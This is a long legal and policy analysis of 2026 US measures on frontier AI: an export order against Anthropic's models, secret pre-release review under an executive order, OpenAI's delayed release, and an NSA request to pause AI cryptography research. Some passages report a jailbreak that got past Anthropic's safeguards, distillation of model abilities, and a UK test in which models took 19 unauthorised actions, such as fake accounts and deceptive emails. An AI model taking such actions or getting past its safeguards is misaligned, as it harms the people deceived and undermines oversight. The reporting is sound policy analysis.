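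The order depends mainly on the last possibility, that access is itself an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the company does not hand over the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website in June. In 2016, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user receives an answer but never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

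Commerce could reply that users can extract the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model then acquires some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have done this to its models. If enough answers amount to a partial copy, giving users access begins to resemble transferring the model gradually.

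Harvard Law Review responds that the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with much effort, work out the source code from it. The mere possibility of extraction is therefore not a release. The comparison helps less with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But Anthropic does not send users abroad a copy of Fable in any form, so Commerce would still have to explain how the answers amount to one.

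The distillation argument also depends on scale. Copying Fable might take hundreds of thousands of exchanges, while a nurse in Toronto who wants help with a spreadsheet needs about five. The argument could support limits on heavy use, or a duty to look for networks of linked accounts, but it gives little reason to block the nurse. Officials may have had distillation in mind, since Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

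In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items under its authority. The House acted mainly because Chinese companies were renting restricted chips through cloud services. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. It is modest evidence, because only one chamber has passed it and Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. BIS's own past opinions are stronger evidence against Commerce, since the agency would have to explain why it now reads the same words differently.

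Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order. Lawyers who had seen the letter were more critical. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought Lutnick had drafted it so badly that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. If he was right, Anthropic could have kept Fable online for everyone and restricted only the weights. But it would have risked criminal penalties if a judge later disagreed.

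Commerce could also have published a rule. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified, which Commerce could have used to set technical thresholds for every developer. Such a rule would have made clear which models needed a licence, but not whether access to a model is an export.

### Why sanctions law fits no better

The government might have used IEEPA, the emergency-powers law from the tariff case, which also underlies most American sanctions. Its advantage over export law is that the government would not need to show that anyone released technology. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia.

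But a 1988 amendment to IEEPA bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which include books, films, news and arguably a chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review adds that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, which let Commerce act within hours.

IEEPA requires an emergency, and the government could have relied on the one Trump declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. But that declaration was designed for technology entering the United States, and it tells agencies to determine which countries or people are adversaries. Every citizen of Britain and Canada would be hard to include among them. Commerce also cannot simply borrow the Treasury's broader approach to cloud services, because Commerce's power comes from a different statute.

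### Court review and the Legion lawsuit

A company that thinks an "is informed" letter is unlawful has few ways to challenge it. Export controls are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the company cannot ask a judge to set the letter aside as arbitrary. Loper Bright may not help much either, because it rested on the same Act.

A company can still bring two kinds of claim. The first is that the order violates the Constitution, for example because it punishes criticism of the government or restricts computer code that counts as speech. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it showed why the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked" the company out "forever", which might have helped Anthropic with a retaliation claim. But Lutnick made the decision, and Anthropic would have had to prove his motive or the president's. The second is that the secretary acted entirely outside his powers.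 In Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass". The agency must have violated a specific prohibition, and an ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough. A judge could therefore think that Commerce had misread "release" and still rule for the department.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. It was preparing to list its shares, and Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the listing. But one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

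Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and that the order exceeded the export statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also argued that Fable was informational material. Unusually for a plaintiff, Legion had the advantage of being able to describe daily damage to its business without having to defend how Anthropic had handled the jailbreak. But the letter applied to Anthropic, and only Anthropic could apply for a licence or offer the government new safeguards.

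The case ended before any judge ruled on the order. Legion dropped it after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by the law firm that represented the company.

If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal by the weapons maker U.S. Ordnance against the State Department on this ground, and also vacated the lower court's opinion. The government made a similar argument about its former controls on files for 3-D-printed guns in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). Legion would have had a reasonable answer, because the D.C. Circuit dismissed the 2007 case after seeing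 no reasonable expectation that the government would repeat its actions, whereas Lutnick expressly kept the option of restoring the controls.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria, and requested answers by 26 June.

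At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. BIS had not made that evaluation itself. Kessler said this was the job of CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. That division of work is sensible, since CAISI has the technical staff. But a finding that a model is dangerous does not establish a risk of military-intelligence use, and Kessler did not explain how BIS had inferred one from the other.

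### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but the first talks stalled two days later. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, while CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model. The company says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, because strong safeguards can still miss a particular technique.

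The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a blog post on LessWrong, quotes the security expert Alex Stamos warning that American models would become much less useful for defending networks and that security companies would turn to Chinese ones. The post considers the warning exaggerated and expects the safeguards to become less restrictive over time.

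Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about unknown users, since it could check each organisation on a list.

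On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the commitments that Lutnick cited. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and report malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The company's own announcement was more specific:

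- Designated government partners will get early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also give officials its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
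- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument on 12 June, although officials who thought the technique opened up all of Mythos's abilities would have given it a much higher score.

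Anthropic already did much of this under its testing agreement with CAISI. The main change is the consequence of a breach. NIST's announcement of similar agreements with other developers mentioned no penalty, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic "fail[s] to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion and was not neutral, but its description of the letter is accurate. Anthropic had said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a fair and transparent process set out in law.

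The export order also affects companies that never received a letter. Ten days before it, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for voluntary review. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's process. By then, OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though it was under no export order.

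## Pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, the order behind Kessler's warning, lets the government examine a developer's most capable models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, critics have argued that a developer cannot really decline.

### The text of the order

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer systems against attackers who use AI. For example, it creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate repairs to software flaws. In Section 3, which deals with new models, Trump gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

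Officials first had to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate". Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone culture a pathogen would not be covered.

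The second task was to design a "voluntary framework". A developer could use it to ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. The order mentions critical infrastructure as a reason for early access, so a bank or an electricity company might be a partner.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 September, the government's access could begin on 2 August. The order does not determine when the public gets the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written soon after the signing, warned that a model might stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely.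 At least formally, the developer would have to agree to that.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version, with a 90-day review, in May. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that he postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the administration's later actions, including the export order, a "stark contradiction" of this clause. That is fair as a description of the policy, but legally the clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as a source of licensing power. They can still use their powers under other laws, which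 section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also contains the standard wording that nobody can enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue an official for ignoring the disclaimer.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not release it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework at the White House with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, although one source said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

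People briefed on the meetings described its main terms to reporters. The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks".
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework. It explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release.
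- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Companies should submit a version close to the one they plan to release.

Nolan takes the limits on employees to apply to the developer's own staff. If that is right, they may be the most burdensome term for a company that uses its newest model to write code, because the company could lose much of that use for a month. The limits also address a real risk, since a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's agents were testing an unreleased model in the period that led to the hack of Hugging Face.

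The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The distinction will become harder to justify if open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might include open models later. That could bring in American developers of open models, but probably not Chinese ones. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

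Even companies that wanted to take part had trouble finding out how. *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that sources still did not know how to approach the government, who would review a model, or which models were covered. One source summarised the definition as officials telling companies that the companies themselves know when they are making a new frontier model. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA, which has the main technical role, wanted access to every model, and that its deputy director would not say which companies were participating.

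On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. It also wanted to know which companies participate and what legal authority the government relies on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

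The government did have to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which the government sent on 30 October. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government pointed to only one record for its legal authority, a 24 May draft of an executive order that includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers. The other 28 records are messages to AI labs, dated between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. Officials took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

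The government said that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security and withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information. In August, the White House official had suggested that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them. Officials may have classified the document later, or the White House official may have been imprecise. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

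### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but instead gave it to a group of vetted partners. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were about 20. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress quotes both statements.

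OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, as a company might do out of courtesy. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The list of withheld records fits Altman's version better, because its earliest message clearing partners dates from the day before the preview, though the list does not identify the model.

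On 8 July the Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release after 12 days, well under the 30 days in the order, but the order's process did not yet exist. The benchmarks and framework were not due until August, so officials asked OpenAI to wait before they were required to have a threshold for deciding which models to delay. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals, according to PYMNTS. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request* reports that OpenAI complied but said it opposed making government previews a permanent requirement.

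### Other models that officials may have held back

GPT-5.6 is the only model a developer has publicly said it delayed under this programme, but there were probably others. The messages that cleared partners continued for ten weeks after OpenAI's wide release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. It said the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

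VandeHei does not name the models or explain what "rejected" means. It might mean that officials asked a company to add safeguards and it agreed, or that they threatened an export order. He may also be counting Fable and Mythos, which the government openly forced offline. OpenAI halted a new model in September, but this does not confirm the report because the company attributed the decision to its own safety standards. Two days after VandeHei's article, the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but the agency was responding to reports about a separate request on encryption research.

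### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company to do something they could not order it to do, and may try hard to persuade it, but they may not use threats to get around the Constitution. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited one distributor soon after each notice to ask what he had done about it, and the distributor stopped selling the books. Although the commission had no power to ban anything, the Court struck down the scheme as informal censorship, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats".

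The Court returned to the subject in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, publicly urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA. According to the NRA, she also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their legal violations if they stopped insuring gun organisations. The justices unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment.

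Under Vullo, a judge asks whether the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts generally consider the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive.

If an official had told OpenAI, "We would like two more weeks, but this is your decision," that would be persuasion, even if the company felt uncomfortable refusing. If the official had added, "We would hate to send you the letter we sent Anthropic," a court would probably see a threat. Nobody has published what officials told OpenAI, so anyone applying the test to GPT-5.6 has to rely on the circumstances.

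The known wording favours the government, since OpenAI called it a request and the order it followed is voluntary. Altman's comment about "approving" customers is evidence against the government, because people do not normally need approval for something they are free to do. But the comment comes from a report of what Altman told staff, and it describes how the preview would work, not how officials asked for it.

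Authority is the factor that most favors OpenAI. Section 3 gives officials no power to block a release, but Commerce had used its power over exports two weeks earlier to take a competitor's models offline. Commerce also cleared GPT-5.6. Doubts about the export order's legality would not have reassured OpenAI much, because a company that ignores such an order risks criminal penalties. Bantam Books also helps OpenAI, because the Rhode Island commission lost that case even though it could only recommend that someone else prosecute.

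It is less clear that OpenAI perceived a threat. It abandoned a planned launch and said publicly that it was disappointed, but a company can be annoyed by a request without fearing punishment for refusing. OpenAI has not publicly said that anyone threatened it. It may also have thought a short preview was sensible, since Just Security cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

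There is no public evidence that officials mentioned consequences, but a threat does not have to be explicit, and the shutdown of Fable was so recent that officials had no need to bring it up. Kessler's later remark about the "tools" at his agency's disposal shows that at least one senior official expected companies to see the shutdown as a warning, but he made it after OpenAI had agreed.

On these facts, OpenAI could plausibly claim that it was coerced, and the government's messages might prove or disprove the claim. But coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a separate opinion in Vullo. The officials in Rhode Island and New York were accused of suppressing ideas, while those who delayed GPT-5.6 were apparently worried about hacking, and nobody has suggested that they objected to the views in its output.

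OpenAI could answer that releasing a model is a form of publishing. Courts are suspicious of any system that makes speakers get official approval before publishing, whatever its purpose. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a showing. The preview of GPT-5.6 had no comparable safeguards. But courts have not settled whether a model is speech, and a judge might treat a model's ability to break into computers as conduct that the government can regulate.

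The company could also argue that Commerce exceeded its powers, which would not require a finding about speech. It would need a final decision to challenge. The clearance of 8 July looks like one, because clearing a release makes little sense without the power to stop it. The government would reply that it had only told OpenAI it no longer had concerns.

### Why no developer has sued

No developer is publicly known to have sued over a pre-release review. The simplest reason is that a lawsuit takes longer than the delay. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon, which is fast for a court, while OpenAI's preview lasted 12 days. Once the government had cleared the model, a judge might have found nothing left to decide.

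A developer would also be suing the officials who will review its next model and whose colleagues buy its products. Winning could make its position worse, because if a court held that the government's request had no legal force, Commerce could send an "is informed" letter next time, which would be harder to challenge.

Leading developers may also benefit from the programme. Just Security argues that they gain a partnership with the White House, influence over the rules and the status of government-approved suppliers, while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. It suggests they may gain more from this than from comprehensive regulation. The export order makes that argument less convincing, because it showed how suddenly a favoured position can disappear. Even so, a 12-day delay is a small burden for a large company if it also gets to help write the framework.

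In Bantam Books, the publishers sued, although the notices had gone to their distributor. A customer excluded from the GPT-5.6 preview might also have sued, but would have had to show that the government, and not OpenAI's own judgment, caused the exclusion. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), social media users failed to show that pressure from officials had caused platforms to restrict their posts. Causation would have been easier to show here because OpenAI publicly blamed the government's request for the delay. But few customers would sue over a 12-day delay.

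### The debate over "de facto licensing"

A licensing system requires permission, applies a standard for granting it, and penalises those who proceed without it. Critics with very different politics think the administration now does all three in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary preapproval, and considered the prediction confirmed on the day of OpenAI's preview. The left-leaning Center for American Progress acknowledges that no single step creates a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one.

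*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this kind of review is worse than the formal system used for medicines, which Cato also dislikes. A drug company knows which risks the regulator will examine, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal, whereas an AI developer has no public standard to meet and no appeal. Londoño expects companies that refuse testing to face retaliation, and cites Anthropic's experience. But by its own account Anthropic had let the government test Fable, and the dispute was over the later jailbreak. The episode shows that the government can punish a developer severely, but not that it will do so merely for declining a review.

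The best evidence of whether review is voluntary would be a developer that refused it and released its model anyway. If Commerce then did nothing, "voluntary" would be accurate. No such case is publicly known. Either every company has agreed, which could reflect fear or a belief that the reviews are reasonable, or the government has kept the refusals secret as well.

Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately stop any mandatory system without a plausible statutory basis. The export order showed how an agency can avoid that by citing a statute that at least arguably authorizes the order and withdrawing the order before a judge rules.

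Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but outsiders could not check, because the government will not release the partners' names. More ordinary advantages are likely too. A software company that receives a model a month before its competitors can use it to improve its products, whatever the reason it got access. Just Security notes that within a day of the signing, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising clients to approach agencies about becoming trusted partners.

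Smaller developers have a related complaint. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies the White House did not brief may stay out of the framework because they know too little about it. Nolan found that some developers of open models worried about being excluded, since customers might prefer government-approved closed models. Others thought exclusion would help them, because they would face fewer obstacles while trying to catch up.

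IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, calling the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Officials can point out that the leading companies commented on the framework and accepted it, and that Trump shortened the review when the industry objected. People defending the secrecy told Mitchell that national security requires it and that the framework is still changing. The security argument is convincing for the benchmarks, because a published hacking test would reveal to foreign governments what American agencies look for, and a developer could train a model to stay just below the threshold.

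Some people think review is worth having even without a statute. VandeHei, despite the comparison to a secret regulator, called the cooperation on encryption "smart, proactive thinking". He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test top models properly. The Brennan Center (2026) has many questions about the order but thinks it recognizes that the government cannot stay uninvolved. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service says reviewers may find vulnerabilities and possible abuses earlier, but warns that a store of sensitive information about models could itself attract attackers.

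There is some evidence that government testing produces useful information. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and Anthropic's Mythos 5. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including fake accounts and deceptive emails. Mythos was responsible for 17 of them. The testers had switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access, so ordinary users would not necessarily see this behaviour. The results came after the American government had cleared both models. Outsiders do not know what the American reviewers tested, so they cannot judge whether the reviewers missed something or decided the risk was acceptable. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* similarly objects that the public cannot examine the benchmarks for quality or relevance.

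Many of the critics accept that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and court review. Londoño also wants a statute, limited to significant risks. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Until Congress acts, officials could answer part of the criticism by publishing who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how a developer can object, while keeping the hacking tests secret.

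## The request to pause cryptography research

In autumn 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked AI developers to stop internal research on weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep bank transfers, email and military messages private. The NSA also tests these developers' unreleased models. It had reason to care about the research results because it both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.

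### What the companies found and what the agency asked

The talks began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause the research.

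Anthropic was still publishing some work of this kind in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that affected no system in use. The later, unpublished findings concern cryptography that people rely on, and neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods.

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times' account, in which the NSA wanted both companies to halt the work and confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to keep the company's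 AI away from such problems because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He may have been responding to the NSA or acting on his own judgment. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused, but VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had.

The NSA has also shown the companies proposed rules. Employees would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reports that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research and that the NSA's legal authority is unclear.

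Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. Barrett reported the NSA's response that it was not slowing AI, but that is weak evidence that it never asked for a pause. An agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe it was not slowing AI as a whole.

### The joint statement of 5 December

The public first heard about the findings on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It said the discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat" (notice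 reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements that followed on 5 December as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the administration to calm people.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards partly meet one of the NSA's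 proposed rules.

The companies did not mention an NSA request or say they had paused anything. They wrote in the present tense that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release, called this best practice, and cited an argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. This looks like a polite objection to a pause, but it is compatible with the press reports, since a company can measure a model's abilities without developing the attacks further.

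Sam Altman was more accommodating the next day. He told a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government had "correctly" decided that "who sees what when" was up to the government. These remarks would make it hard for OpenAI to argue later that officials had coerced it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed" to do in the non-binding White House accord.

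### If the companies had refused

The NSA has no general power to regulate private companies. It reportedly wanted the companies to pause their cryptography research, but most of the laws it might have used restrict what people disclose.

Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. The NSA can classify its own analysis of what Anthropic reported, but it cannot classify Anthropic's research notes unless the company did the work under a government contract or built on classified material.

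Secrecy agreements offer a way around that limit. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review and took his profits from a book he had not submitted, although the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified. People with security clearances also sign secrecy agreements, so the proposed clearance rule would give the government power over the researchers that it lacks over their employers. Soghoian's understanding, given in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that people who know the findings are already sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own work after the government classified it.

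The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private ideas only through the patent system. If an agency finds that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the applicant to keep it secret, and disobeying the order is a crime. In 1978 the NSA had such orders placed on two encryption devices, one invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and the other by a group in Seattle. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within months. A lab can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and a purely mathematical discovery would not qualify for one.

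Congress went much further for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March, fearing that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The magazine printed the article in November.

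No statute comparable to the Atomic Energy Act covers cryptography. Warren had stressed that the Act authorised injunctions, which helped him distinguish his case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Suppose a lab rejected the NSA's request and announced that it would publish a working attack in 30 days. The government could ask for an injunction without a statute, but it would have to overcome a heavy presumption against stopping speech in advance. Justice Potter Stewart's test in 1971 was whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The lab would quote the government's assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Officials could answer that this was true only while the attack stayed secret. A judge might well briefly block publication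 while deciding, as Warren did, especially if the attack exposed hospitals or banks. If the lab continued its research without publishing, the government would have no disclosure to stop.

### Export rules and the Bernstein rulings

Export controls give the government a better starting point because they already cover some products designed to defeat encryption, and the technology for making them. A lab might therefore need a licence to show a foreign employee an unpublished attack. That would seriously burden companies that hire cryptographers from around the world, but a team of Americans could continue the work without exporting anything.

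The rules also exempt published information, and scientific and mathematical research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy restrictions on it. A lab can therefore escape the controls by publishing an attack, but may remain subject to them if it keeps the attack secret, as the NSA would prefer. A project could lose its exemption by agreeing to the NSA's restrictions.

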